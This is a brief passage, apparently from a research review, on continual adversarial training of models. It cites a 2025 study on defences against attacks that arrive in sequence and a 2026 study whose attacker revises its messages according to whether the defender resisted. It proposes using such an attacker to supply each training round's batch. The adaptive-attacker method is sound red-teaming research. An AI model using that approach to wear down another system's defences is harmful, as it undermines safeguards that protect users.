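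No published study seems to compare these methods over rounds in which each batch comes from the current model's failures. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) studies defences against types of attack that arrive in sequence, but leaves the reduction of catastrophic forgetting to future work. The attacker in *CLaaS* (2026), a study of continual learning from few examples, revises its messages based on whether the defender resisted them. Such an attacker could supply each round's batch for this comparison.
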